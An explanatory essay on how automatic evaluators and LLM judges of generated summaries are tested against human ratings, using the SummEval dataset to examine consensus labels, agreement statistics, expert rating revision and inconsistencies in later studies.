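# One human label or all the human ratings: how evaluators of generated text are tested, with SummEval as the main case

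## What it means to test an evaluator against human ratings

The most direct way to test a program that writes summaries, translations or answers to questions is to have people read its output. They might, for example, rate each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, meaning how well its sentences fit together. But human rating is slow and expensive, and it must be repeated for every new version of the program, so researchers look for automatic substitutes. An *evaluator* is any automatic method that takes a generated text and returns a score for it.

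Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, sort evaluators into three families. The oldest includes BLEU (2002), designed for machine translation, and ROUGE (2004), designed for summaries. Both count the words and short word sequences that a generated text shares with a human-written one, so a good paraphrase can score badly. Methods such as BERTScore (2020) reduce this problem by converting both texts into lists of numbers that represent meaning and measuring how close the lists are, but two sentences with opposite meanings can also be close. The newest family consists of large language models that receive a text with instructions for rating it. A *judge* is a language model prompted or trained to act as an evaluator.

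Summaries are hard for all evaluators to score because one article can have many good summaries. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) collected human ratings for 1,600 machine-written summaries of 100 news articles. Each article also has eleven human-written summaries for comparison. *References Matter* (Casola, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used ROUGE to score each of the eleven against the other ten. The average was only about 28.5 out of 100, even though people wrote all of these summaries. On another version of ROUGE, the highest- and lowest-scoring human summaries of the same article were about 35 points apart on average, while the spread among the machine-written summaries was under 20.

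Casola and colleagues repeatedly drew one human summary per article at random and used ROUGE and BLEU to rank summarisation systems against those summaries. The rankings from different draws agreed only weakly to moderately, so which system looked best depended a good deal on whose summaries were used. Even so, ROUGE appeared in 79% of the recent summarisation conference papers they surveyed.

### Two meanings of "reference"

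A *reference summary* is a human-written model answer that evaluators like ROUGE need as an input. A *reference label* is a single number that stands for all the human ratings of a summary on some quality. An evaluator can produce a score without the label, but researchers need it afterwards to check whether the score was any good. Researchers use the word "gold" for both, so the two are easy to confuse.

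A judge can work without reference summaries, and researchers used judges that way in 66% of the cases that Casola and colleagues found. But testing a judge still requires human ratings. The newest evaluators therefore largely avoid the problem of choosing one good summary out of many, but testing them raises a similar problem, because several people rate the same summary and researchers have to decide what to conclude from their ratings.

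*Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) points out that language researchers accepted early that summarisation has no objectively correct output. They have been slower to apply the same caution to human ratings, and the usual test of an evaluator still reduces the ratings for each item to one label.

### How the test runs

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure. Researchers collect a sample of generated texts and write rating instructions. Several people rate each text, and an LLM judge rates the same texts under the same instructions. The researchers then combine each text's human ratings into one label and calculate how well the judge's ratings agree with the labels. Tests of older evaluators are much the same, but use a score such as ROUGE in place of the judge's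 rating.

An *item* is one text to be rated on one quality. A text can score high on one quality and low on another. One SummEval summary, about a guard at Buckingham Palace who slipped on a manhole cover, repeats the word "camera" three times in a row. The experts gave it an average of 5.0 for consistency with the article and 1.7 for fluency. Another summary of the same story reads smoothly but says the incident was "caught on a manhole cover", and it averaged 4.7 for fluency and 2.0 for consistency. SummEval also rates coherence and relevance, so each summary makes four items.

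If the agreement is good, researchers go on to use the evaluator on texts that nobody has rated, where it may not agree with people as well. Oliva and colleagues compared the studies that introduced the best-known evaluators and found that nearly all of them reported good correlations with human judgment, but they used different tasks, datasets and statistics, so success in one setting is weak evidence about another. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) had 11 language models rate the items in 20 datasets, including SummEval, and the match with human ratings varied widely across datasets and the qualities being rated. They advise checking a judge against human ratings for the particular task before relying on it. That advice does not depend on the models they tested, which are now well out of date.

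### One summary, three possible targets

Suppose three people rate a summary for coherence and give it 5, 5 and 2. There are at least three things an evaluator could be asked to match.

One way to test an evaluator is against a single label, which researchers derive from the human ratings using a *consensus rule*. Here the majority rating and the median are both 5, while the mean is 4. Whichever rule the researchers choose, they compare the evaluator's output with one number.

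Researchers can also keep the three ratings separate and compare the evaluator with each rater in turn, much as they might compare one rater with another. An evaluator that returns 5 then agrees exactly with two of the three raters, while one that returns 4 agrees with none of them, even though it matches the mean exactly.

The last is the *human distribution*, the share of raters who chose each score: two thirds for 5, one third for 2, nothing for the rest. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, write this for $N$ raters as

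$$p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}(y_j = i),$$

where $y_j$ is the rating from person $j$ and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if that rating equals $i$ and 0 otherwise. In words, count the people who chose score $i$ and divide by the number of people. The majority label is simply the $i$ with the largest $p_i$. To be compared with a distribution, an evaluator has to produce one as well. A language model can do this, because it assigns a probability to every word or number it might write next, and its probabilities for the scores 1 to 5 form a *judge distribution*.

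The distribution of ratings can't be recovered from a single label, because different distributions can produce the same label. Ratings of 5, 5 and 2 have the same majority as 5, 5 and 5, and the same mean as 4, 4 and 4. One of the SummEval summaries of the guard's fall has an average coherence of 2.7 from three experts, so their ratings added up to 8. They may have given it 3, 3 and 2, nearly agreeing that it was mediocre, or 5, 2 and 1, with one of them thinking it flawless. Chen and colleagues object to single labels because they discard the diversity and uncertainty in the human ratings.

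With only three raters, however, the share who chose each score is always a multiple of one third, and the distribution is a rough estimate of what a larger group would have chosen. An evaluator that matches it closely may be matching chance variation in those three ratings.

### Two ways to put a number on agreement

Two statistics are very common in this work. Krippendorff's alpha usually measures how closely the human raters match one another (*human–human agreement*), while rank correlation usually measures how well an evaluator matches the humans.

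Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines alpha as

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

$D_o$ is the disagreement that the raters show on the same items, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the same ratings were assigned to the items at random. Alpha is 1 when the raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce, in which case their ratings give no reliable information about the items. It is negative when they disagree more than chance predicts.

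Correcting for chance can make a large difference. In a worked example by Krippendorff, two people answer a yes-or-no question about ten items and agree on six. Of their 20 answers, 14 are "no", and two people who answer "no" at that rate would often agree even without looking at the items. The disagreement expected by chance is about 0.44 and the observed disagreement is 0.40, so alpha is only 0.095.

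Alpha works with any number of raters and can be calculated when some ratings are missing. On a numerical scale, it can also weight each disagreement by the squared difference between the ratings, so a 5 against a 2 counts nine times as much as a 5 against a 4. In a larger example with four raters, Krippendorff gets 0.743 when every disagreement counts the same and 0.849 when the same data are weighted by squared difference. An alpha is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers state which version they used.

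Rank correlation measures how closely an evaluator's ordering of items matches the ordering from human ratings, regardless of the distances between scores. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if there is no tendency either way, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. One common version, Kendall's tau, is the number of pairs that people and the evaluator put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If people rank four summaries A, B, C, D and an evaluator ranks them A, C, B, D, they agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Spearman's rho, the other common version, is calculated from the rank positions.

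Fabbri and colleagues averaged the scores for each summarisation system in SummEval, then used tau to compare each evaluator's averages with the experts'. For coherence, ROUGE-1, which counts matching single words, had a tau of 0.25. Ignoring ties, this means it ordered five out of every eight pairs of systems as the experts did, compared with four expected by chance.

An evaluator that scores every summary one point too low still has a rank correlation of 1 with the human ratings. This error doesn't matter for deciding which of two systems is better, but it is a serious defect for anyone who wants to discard all summaries that score below 3. Researchers can also group the items in several ways before computing the correlation, for instance by system or across the whole dataset. In *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) tried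 12 combinations of grouping and coefficient on six datasets and found that the choice affected the conclusions about the evaluators.

### Why raters differ

The lone 2 in the example could have several causes. The rater may have made a mistake, such as misreading a sentence, losing concentration or clicking on the wrong number. Or the text or the instructions may have been unclear. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", in which either the bird or the cage could be what talks. Instructions can be unclear too, for example if they don't specify whether bad grammar should lower a coherence score. Finally, the rater may have understood both the text and the task and held a different view, since readers differ in whether they forgive an abrupt jump between two sentences.

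Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, group the causes of disagreement differently, by whether they arise in the data, the task design or the annotator (the person who does the rating). They attribute both slips and personal preferences to the annotator. They also note that the causes interact, since a vague instruction leaves more room for personal habit.

The terms have changed as researchers have come to understand these causes better. Uma and colleagues used the term "disagreement" in their survey, and found disagreement even in tasks that look objective, such as deciding whether a word is an adjective or a noun. A year later, one of them, Barbara Plank, proposed the term *human label variation* in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022). Plank argued that "disagreement" suggests that the views in question cannot all hold, whereas often two or more answers are plausible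 at once. The new term covers such plausible differences, whether they come from ambiguous items, uncertain raters or real differences of opinion, but not slips of attention, which Plank counts as errors. Differences caused by badly written instructions are harder to classify as either variation or error.

The reason one rater gave a 2 when the other two gave 5s affects the choice of target, but it can't be determined from the scores alone. If the 2 was a slip, a single label of 5 improves on the raw ratings, and an evaluator that reproduced their distribution would reproduce the mistake. If the 2 was a considered opinion, a label of 5 discards the view of one of the three readers.

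### What depends on the choice

Researchers use evaluators to compare systems in papers, and developers use them every day to compare one version of a program with the next. Developers sometimes also use them to train systems. For at least two summarisers in the SummEval collection, they used ROUGE scores as a reward during training, so the programs learned to write summaries that score highly on ROUGE. If a test leads people to choose the wrong evaluator, that error affects both the comparisons and the systems trained with it.

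In the final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan and colleagues measured how large the error can be by testing nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. The standard test uses *forced choice*, a rating form that makes people pick exactly one option even if several seem right. Judges selected with this test performed up to 31% worse than judges selected with an alternative test, in which people could mark every option they found reasonable. This happens because people and models resolve doubtful cases differently. A person who finds both "yes" and "no" defensible may lean towards "yes" where the model leans towards "no", and a forced-choice form records this as a contradiction.

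The 31% is the largest gap, so the usual loss may be much smaller. But the forced choice that produces it is common, and SummEval's 1-to-5 scale is an example. An expert who hesitated between a 3 and a 4 had to pick one.

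## The ratings in SummEval

Fabbri and colleagues collected the SummEval ratings because many evaluators had been developed and tested on older datasets, whose summaries were worse than those of newer systems. Evaluators' scores mostly agree on summaries of that quality but diverge on better ones, so a good result on the old data was weak evidence that an evaluator would work well on newer systems. Fabbri and colleagues drew 100 articles at random from the test portion of CNN/DailyMail, a standard collection of news stories with bullet-point summaries, and had people rate the summaries that 16 systems from 2017 to 2019 had written for each article.

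Most later studies use 1,600 summaries, one from each of 16 systems for each of 100 articles. However, the results table in the original paper has 17 rows for systems, and *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) reports 1,700 examples. Eight people rated each summary on four qualities, so 1,600 summaries give 51,200 scores, 19,200 of them from experts.

### How people rated the summaries

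Raters first read the article and then scored several summaries of it on one page, giving each summary a number from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on each quality. The instructions define the qualities as follows:

- Coherence concerns the sentences taken together. A coherent summary has a clear structure and builds from sentence to sentence, where an incoherent one is a heap of related facts.
- Consistency is factual agreement with the article. The summary should contain only statements that the article supports, and raters were supposed to penalise invented facts.
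- Fluency concerns individual sentences: their grammar, capitalisation and formatting.
- Relevance is the choice of content. The summary should keep the important information, and raters were supposed to penalise repetition and excess detail.

A true statement can therefore lower the consistency score if it isn't in the article. This happened to the human-written reference summaries, some of which contain links and teasers for other stories. One includes "click here for the latest manchester united news", and the experts gave it an average of 2.0 for consistency.

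Fabbri and colleagues included the article's reference summary in every set to give raters a common point of comparison. The references were uneven in quality. Many CNN/DailyMail references are just bullet points joined together, and the references averaged 3.26 for coherence, lower than 12 of the 17 systems in the results table. The rest of each set varied from rater to rater because the researchers shuffled both the sets and the order within them, so two people may have scored the same summary alongside different ones. If a mediocre summary looks better next to bad ones, some of the disagreement in SummEval comes from this shuffling rather than from how the raters read the text.

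Five of the eight ratings for each summary came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for short paid tasks. The researchers accepted only workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia with at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 97%, and set the pay to average 12 dollars an hour. They added three experts because earlier research had found that non-experts can rate summaries very differently from experts and agree less among themselves. The experts had all written about summarisation, two for academic conferences and one for an undergraduate thesis. They followed the same instructions as the crowd workers, and each rated all 1,600 summaries.

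### The second round of expert rating

After the first round, the experts' alpha was 0.413, lower than the crowd workers' 0.492. Fabbri and colleagues considered both values unacceptable and asked the experts to recheck their largest disagreements. If an expert's score was more than two points from another expert's, and the other two experts were within one point of each other, that expert had to recheck the score. If two scores were more than two points apart but no two experts were that close, all three rechecked theirs. The experts could see one another's first-round scores as they rechecked.

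On a five-point scale, a gap of more than two points means three or four, so all three experts have to reconsider only when their scores are 5, 3 and 1. For any other scores with a gap that large, only one expert does. In the earlier example of 5, 5 and 2, the expert who gave the 2 has to reconsider, knowing that both colleagues chose 5. Ratings of 5, 5 and 3 stay as they are because the gap is only two points.

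The second round raised alpha to 0.713. The increase is this large partly because this version of alpha squares the differences between ratings. Ratings of 5, 5 and 2 contain two gaps of three points, which contribute 9 + 9 = 18 to the disagreement on that item. If the dissenting expert moves from 2 to 4, each gap shrinks to one point and the total falls to 2, a reduction of eight ninths.

Fabbri and colleagues wanted to correct obvious mistakes, and some of the isolated scores probably were mistakes. They also saw a risk that experts would drift towards the first-round average, so they encouraged them to remain critical and to discuss contested cases. But the rule selects scores only by the size of the gap, so experts are asked to reconsider carefully formed minority opinions as well as slips. The value of 0.713 therefore measures how closely the experts agreed after seeing one another's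 answers. The first-round value of 0.413 better indicates how closely three such experts agree when each works alone, although it is affected by their slips.

The ratings in general circulation appear to be the revised ones. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) reports that the experts' scores differ by 0.51 points on average and that the average correlation between two experts is 0.74, which fits the second round much better than the first. This helps narrow down the scores of the summary in the previous section whose three coherence ratings add up to 8. Scores of 5, 2 and 1 are possible only if the expert who gave the 5 kept it when it was checked. Scores of 3, 3 and 2, or of 4, 2 and 2, would have passed without a check.

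Researchers have since copied the two-round procedure and made it stricter. *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024) describes a dataset of product-review summaries scored by three raters. Whenever their scores for an item differed by two or more points, the raters discussed it until all three scores were within one point of each other. *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025) reports that the same rule raised average agreement on another 14,700 ratings from 0.70 to 0.86. Agreement on specificity, the quality with the lowest initial agreement, rose from 0.61 to 0.84.

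SummEval's experts could keep an isolated score. Under the stricter rule, an item's final ratings can differ by at most one point, however far apart the raters were at first. A judge that gave some probability to both 2 and 5 for divisive summaries would look wrong every time, because the rule doesn't allow final ratings that far apart.

### Most consistency and fluency scores are 5

The experts mostly agreed on two of the four qualities, consistency and fluency. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026), a study of how to adjust judges so that they reproduce the distribution of human ratings, found that about 85% of the expert ratings for these two qualities are 5. Calderon and colleagues give 89% for consistency. Their figure is for majority labels, which may explain why it is higher, since ratings of 5, 5 and 4 become a single 5.

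In *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, Li, Wu and colleagues divided the expert ratings into acceptable (4 or 5) and unacceptable (1 to 3). The table below shows their percentages alongside the lowest and highest average ratings the experts gave any system.

| Quality | Acceptable summaries | Lowest system average | Highest system average |
|---|---|---|---|
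| Coherence | 59.1% | 2.28 | 4.18 |
| Consistency | 90.4% | 3.27 | 4.99 |
| Fluency | 92.9% | 3.65 | 4.94 |
| Relevance | 78.9% | 3.15 | 4.27 |

Much of the skew comes from the systems being rated. Four of them write summaries using only sentences copied from the article, and a copied sentence is nearly always grammatical and faithful to its source. All four averaged at least 4.97 for consistency. Most of the other systems also copy heavily. Of the 17 systems in the results table, 12 averaged 4.8 or more for consistency, and only two averaged below 4. One of those two was GPT-2, an early language model, which the researchers used without training it to summarise. A consistency test on SummEval therefore mostly measures whether an evaluator can spot the errors of a few weak systems.

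The middle of the scale is nearly empty too. Among the majority labels that Calderon and colleagues counted for consistency, 2s make up 7%, 1s and 3s make up 2% each, and there are almost no 4s. The experts seem to have treated consistency almost as a yes-or-no question of whether a summary had a factual error.

Such a distribution makes simple agreement easy. Two raters who drew their scores at random from these labels would match about 80% of the time. An evaluator that returned 5 for every summary would match the majority on 89% of the items. It would also come close to the human distribution on most items, because all or nearly all of the experts chose 5 for them. High agreement on consistency or fluency is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator can tell good summaries from bad ones. Coherence is a more demanding test, since about four in ten summaries are unacceptable and the experts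 still disagreed about it after the second round. Fabbri and colleagues found that coherence and relevance remained the most disputed qualities and suggested that both are inherently subjective.

### The crowd ratings

Three experts give only a rough estimate of a human distribution, and the five additional crowd ratings are of limited help. Fabbri and colleagues averaged the scores within each group and found a correlation close to 0 between the expert and crowd averages.

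In the paper's examples, the experts gave one well-written summary of the palace guard's fall a 5.0 on all four qualities, while the crowd averages were between 3.4 and 3.8. For the version with the "caught on a manhole cover" error, the crowd's average for consistency was 3.4, while the experts' was 2.0. The crowd gave the summary that repeats "camera" a 3.2 for consistency, while the experts gave it a 5.0, perhaps because the workers treated the repetition as a factual problem. Crowd scores were generally similar across the four qualities, so each worker may have rated an overall impression instead of judging each quality separately.

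Other researchers have also found a wide gap between crowd and expert ratings. *HaRiM+* (2022) plots crowd averages against expert averages, and the two look unrelated. Li and colleagues tested whether crowd ratings could identify the summaries that experts found unacceptable. The experts agreed on only 8% of the summaries that the crowd rated unacceptable for consistency. Choosing summaries at random would have worked slightly better, since the experts rejected 9.6% of all summaries for consistency. For coherence, the experts agreed on 46% of the summaries that the crowd rejected, compared with about 41% for a random choice.

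While preparing the data for their own experiments, Lyu and colleagues also found that the five crowd ratings are identical in 807 of the 1,600 records. Five people rating four qualities independently would hardly ever agree exactly, let alone in half of the records, so the most likely cause is a fault in how the ratings were collected or stored. Lyu and colleagues don't explain the copies, and the count of 807 comes only from their inspection. The lack of correlation is much better established. They report correlations of 0.01 to 0.07, in line with the earlier findings.

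The copies can't fully explain that lack of correlation. Five identical whole numbers always average to a whole number, but the crowd averages for the guard summaries include 3.2, 3.4 and 3.8, so the workers behind those averages did not all give the same score. Their averages were still far from the experts'.

The copies may, however, explain why the crowd's alpha looked respectable. An alpha of 0.492 means that the observed disagreement was 0.508 times the disagreement expected by chance. Copied ratings contain no disagreement, so if the 807 records were already in that state when Fabbri and colleagues calculated alpha, all of the disagreement came from the other 793. Its average level in those records was then

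$$0.508 \times \frac{1600}{793} \approx 1.02$$

times the chance level. In other words, the workers whose ratings were not copies agreed with one another no better than chance. This estimate assumes that the copies were present from the start and that the expected disagreement is the same in both halves of the data. Recalculating alpha from the original ratings would be a proper check.

Pooling all eight ratings gives the crowd five of the eight votes. In the 807 affected records, one repeated value therefore decides the majority label whatever the experts thought, and it also decides the median, because five identical values out of eight always occupy the middle two places. If the experts all give a summary 5 and the copied crowd rating is 3, the majority and the median are both 3 and the mean is 3.75. The pooled distribution has at least 62.5% of its weight on the copied score, which would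 look like strong human agreement even though there may have been only one answer. Adding raters normally makes a human distribution more reliable, but adding these copied ratings makes it less reliable.

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) keeps the crowd and expert ratings apart, but its success on SummEval may not carry over to ordinary data. The paper describes a method in which language models look for errors in human labels. To demonstrate it on SummEval, the researchers treated the crowd ratings as the original labels and the expert ratings as the correct ones, then checked whether the experts supported the models' objections. They did not claim to have found errors in SummEval. Errors are much easier to find when the labels have almost nothing to do with the right answers, as in this test, than when careful people have made occasional slips.

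### How later studies use the ratings

Most researchers who test judges on SummEval avoid the crowd ratings, but their tests still differ in ways that affect the results. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) compares the instructions that three groups of researchers gave language models for rating fluency. None of these instructions matched what the human raters had seen.

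SummEval's raters scored fluency, meaning whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical, from 1 to 5. G-Eval, an early and influential judge based on GPT-4, used a scale from 1 to 3 and its own definition, which also covers word choice and how natural the summary sounds. Another team kept the original definition but labelled the lowest score "disfluency", a word for interruptions in speech, and tried a 100-point scale as well as a five-point one. The remaining team gave no definition and had the model either score fluency from 1 to 10 or pick the more fluent of two summaries. The human raters saw several summaries of the same article together, whereas the models in these studies saw one or two at a time.

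A new wording makes a poor result hard to interpret, because the judge may be bad at the task or may have answered a different question than the humans did. Changing the wording isn't necessarily a mistake, though, since a model may need more explanation than a person does. The scale matters most when the target is a distribution. Comparing probabilities for three scores with the shares of raters who chose each of five scores requires first deciding how the two scales correspond, while a rank correlation can be computed without that decision.

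Song, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Consensus: Downward Bias and Role Asymmetry in Multi-Agent LLM Judges*, changed several things at once when they tested whether judges improve by debating each other. They used 700 summaries from seven systems and took the mean of three human ratings as the reference label. Their prompts describe the scores in the same words for all four qualities, and a score of 1 can mean "hallucinations". A judge that follows the prompts literally might lower a summary's fluency score for an invented fact, which SummEval's raters were supposed to penalise under consistency. The paper also calls the three human raters independent, although the experts had seen one another's scores before settling on their final ones. If the seven systems don't include the two weakest, the summaries contain few factual errors for a judge to find.

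The table below compares the main choices that these studies made.

| Study | Human ratings | Summaries | What the researchers did with the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Three experts | 1,600 | Kept the share of experts who chose each score |
| Calderon and colleagues | Three experts | 1,600 | Compared judges with each expert separately |
| Song and colleagues | Three raters | 700 | Took the mean |
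| Li and colleagues | Experts as the standard, crowd workers as a rival to the judges | 1,600 | Divided scores into acceptable and unacceptable |
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Experts and crowd workers as separate groups | 1,700 by their count | Measured agreement with a version of alpha for ordered categories |

Li and colleagues misdescribe the dataset, referring to 1,600 news articles and four crowd workers per summary when the original paper has 100 articles and five workers. Even studies that use the same ratings and the same judge may report results that can't be compared. Lyu and colleagues warn readers not to compare their results for G-Eval with the published ones, because they calculated correlations across all summaries at once, while the G-Eval paper calculated them among the summaries of each article.

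## Turning several ratings into one label

Researchers who test evaluators on the same SummEval ratings do not always use the same reference labels. Song and colleagues took the mean of three ratings, Calderon and colleagues counted majority labels, and others use the median.

### The three consensus rules

As before, $y_1, \dots, y_N$ are the ratings of one item and $p_i$ is the share of raters who chose score $i$. The majority label is then

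$$r^{\text{maj}} = \arg\max_i \, p_i,$$

where "arg max" means the $i$ that makes $p_i$ largest. Strictly, a majority is more than half of the votes, and the most frequent score may have fewer. Among eight raters, three votes are enough if no other score gets more than two. With three raters the distinction disappears, since a score that beats all the others must have at least two of the three votes.

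For the median, sort the ratings from lowest to highest, $y_{(1)} \le \dots \le y_{(N)}$, and take the middle one. When $N$ is odd this is

$$r^{\text{med}} = y_{((N+1)/2)}.$$

When the number of ratings $N$ is even, the median is usually the midpoint of the two middle ratings, so the label can be a value such as 3.5 that no rater could have chosen.

The mean is

$$r^{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} y_j = \sum_i i\,p_i.$$

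The second form multiplies each score by the share of raters who chose it and adds the results. *G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) does the same with a language model as the judge, multiplying each score by the probability the model assigns to it, so the judge's distribution is also reduced to one number.

Each rule is the best choice under a different penalty. The majority label differs from the fewest ratings, the median has the smallest total distance to them, and the mean has the smallest total squared distance. For ratings of 5, 5 and 1, the majority label and the median are both 5, which differs from one rating and is 4 points away from the ratings in total. The mean of 3.67 differs from all three ratings and is 5.33 points away in total, but its sum of squared distances is 10.67, compared with 16 for a label of 5.

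To compare a label with a distribution, researchers often write the label as a distribution too. Chen and colleagues define the *one-hot label*, a row of zeros with a 1 at the most frequent score:

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i = \arg\max_k \, p_k,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For ratings of 5, 5 and 1, the human distribution over scores 1 to 5 is (⅓, 0, 0, 0, ⅔). The one-hot label is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), as if everybody had chosen 5. A judge that gave a third of its probability to 1 and the rest to 5 would match the raters perfectly, but that third would count as an error against the one-hot label.

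### The rule in SummEval and G-Eval

Chen and colleagues present the majority label as typical of classical evaluation and cite SummEval and G-Eval as examples. Both papers reduce the human ratings to single numbers, but the evidence suggests that they use the mean rather than the majority label.

SummEval averages its expert ratings. Fabbri and colleagues report expert scores such as 2.7 and 1.7, which a majority vote among whole-number ratings can't produce.

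Liu and colleagues don't state how they combined the ratings when testing G-Eval, but they say they follow the approach of Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, which introduced the evaluator UniEval. That paper gives an example of the experts' scores for a summary about the footballer Harry Kane, rescaled so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 1. The relevance score is 0.33, or 2.33 on the original scale. This must be the mean of three ratings that add up to 7 (3, 3 and 1, for instance), because the majority and the median would both be whole numbers.

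The results table in G-Eval also repeats, to the third decimal, the correlations that Zhong and colleagues reported for ROUGE, BERTScore and UniEval. Comparing those with G-Eval's own results makes sense only if the human scores were the same, so G-Eval almost certainly used the mean as well. The people who prepared SummEval for MTEB, a collection of tests for text-embedding models, also averaged the three expert ratings, according to their description of the dataset.

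The majority label is a natural choice for SNLI and MNLI, two of the other datasets that Chen and colleagues use. In those datasets, five people decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and such answers can't be averaged. SummEval's ratings can be, so the choice of label affects what Chen and colleagues are comparing when they test their method against conventional training on a single label. Their conventional models learned the most frequent rating, not the averages used in the two papers that Chen and colleagues cite.

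### Four sets of ratings

A label records where the ratings lie but not how much they differ. One measure of the difference is *entropy*,

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where scores that nobody chose contribute nothing. Entropy is 0 if everyone gives the same score and rises as the votes spread over more scores. Its unit is the bit, and with three raters it can't exceed $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$, which requires three different scores.

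| Ratings | Majority | Median | Mean | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.00 | 0 |
| 5, 5, 1 | 5 | 5 | 3.67 | 0.92 |
| 5, 4, 3 | none | 4 | 4.00 | 1.58 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 0 |

The majority label is the same for a summary that all three raters found flawless (5, 5, 5) and one that a rater gave the lowest possible score (5, 5, 1). The median is also the same for these two, and it is 4 for both 5, 4, 3 and 4, 4, 4. The mean differs between the first two summaries but is 4 for both of the others, even though all three raters disagreed on one and agreed on the other.

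Reporting the entropy alongside the mean separates all four rows, but this does not work in general because entropy ignores how far apart the scores are. It is 0.92 for both 5, 5, 1 and 5, 5, 4, and it is higher for 5, 4, 3 than for 5, 5, 1, even though the latter has a gap of four points. The standard deviation takes distance into account and reverses that order, giving about 0.82 for 5, 4, 3 and 1.89 for 5, 5, 1.

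Two different sets of ratings can match on all three statistics. Ratings of 4, 4, 1 and of 5, 2, 2 have the same mean (3), standard deviation (1.41) and entropy (0.92). In the first set, two readers liked the summary and one thought it terrible, while in the second, two disliked it and one thought it flawless. Of these measures, only the median differs between the sets, at 4 for the first and 2 for the second.

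### Counting the loss

Three raters on a five-point scale can produce 35 different combinations of scores, ignoring who gave which score. All three scores are equal in five of these combinations, exactly two are equal in 20 (five choices for the repeated score times four for the other), and all three differ in ten.

The majority rule gives 25 of these 35 sets a label and leaves ten without one. Each of the five labels covers five sets. A label of 5, for example, can come from three 5s or from two 5s and any other score. The median gives every set a label, with five sets at 1, eight at 2, nine at 3, eight at 4 and five at 5. The mean loses less information because it has 13 possible values, but only the two lowest and two highest identify the ratings exactly. A mean of 3 could come from 3, 3, 3; 4, 3, 2; 5, 3, 1; 4, 4, 1; or 5, 2, 2.

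This count treats all 35 sets alike, but real raters produce some of them far more often than others. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports how often SummEval's experts agreed. All three gave the same score on 12% of the coherence items and 14% of the relevance items. On 21% of the coherence items and 19% of the relevance items, fewer than 60% of the ratings matched the median. With three raters, that means only one rating matched (two would be 67%), so the experts gave three different scores and no score had a majority.

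| Experts' scores | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| All three equal | 12% | 14% |
| Two equal, one different | 67% | 67% |
| All three different | 21% | 19% |

The middle row is 100% minus the other two. For comparison, three people choosing scores at random would all agree on 4% of items and give three different scores on 48%. The experts agreed more often than that, but all three rarely gave the same score, even after a second round in which they could see one another's scores.

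For two thirds of the items, one expert's rating differs from the majority label, and about a fifth of the items have no majority label. About 43% of the experts' coherence ratings therefore either differ from the majority label or belong to an item without one. For relevance, the figure is about 41%.

The loss is also greater in the middle of the scale. Elangovan and colleagues grouped the coherence items by their median rating. They found that only about 60% of the ratings matched a median of 2, 3 or 4, and that the experts agreed more often when the median was 1 or 5. They note that people often rate more consistently at the extremes, but part of the pattern is arithmetic. A median of 5 requires at least two 5s, because no score is higher, and a median of 1 requires at least two 1s, because no score is lower. All ten sets without a majority therefore have a median of 2, 3 or 4.

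### Items without a majority

Researchers who use the median or the mean don't have to decide what to do when all three scores differ. Elangovan and colleagues use the median for rating scales and the majority label for unordered categories. Song and colleagues had only two human ratings for each of the 600 Korean essays in their other dataset, so a majority vote would have tied whenever the raters disagreed, and they took the average.

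Chen and colleagues use the majority on SummEval, but their formula picks the largest $p_i$ and has no rule for ties. Common programming tools return the first maximum they find, which is the lowest tied score if scores are stored in order from 1 to 5. If the paper's code works this way, ratings of 5, 4 and 3 become a 3, and the lowest of the three expert ratings becomes the label on about a fifth of the coherence and relevance items.

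They count each quality as a separate item, so their dataset should have 1,600 × 4 = 6,400 items, but they report 5,104 and don't explain the difference. They might have removed the items without a majority. Going by the shares above, that would explain about 640 of the missing 1,296, and the other 656 or so would have to come from consistency and fluency. This is implausible because an item with three different scores has at least two ratings below 5. Those items would account for about 1,310 of the roughly 1,440 ratings below 5 that the experts gave for these two qualities, leaving hardly any for the summaries that the experts agreed were flawed.

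A better guess is that 5,104 is the size of the training set. Chen and colleagues train on 80% of each dataset, and 80% of 6,400 is 5,120, only 16 more than the number they report. They also don't say whether they include the crowd workers' ratings. Including them would change both the labels and the number of ties.

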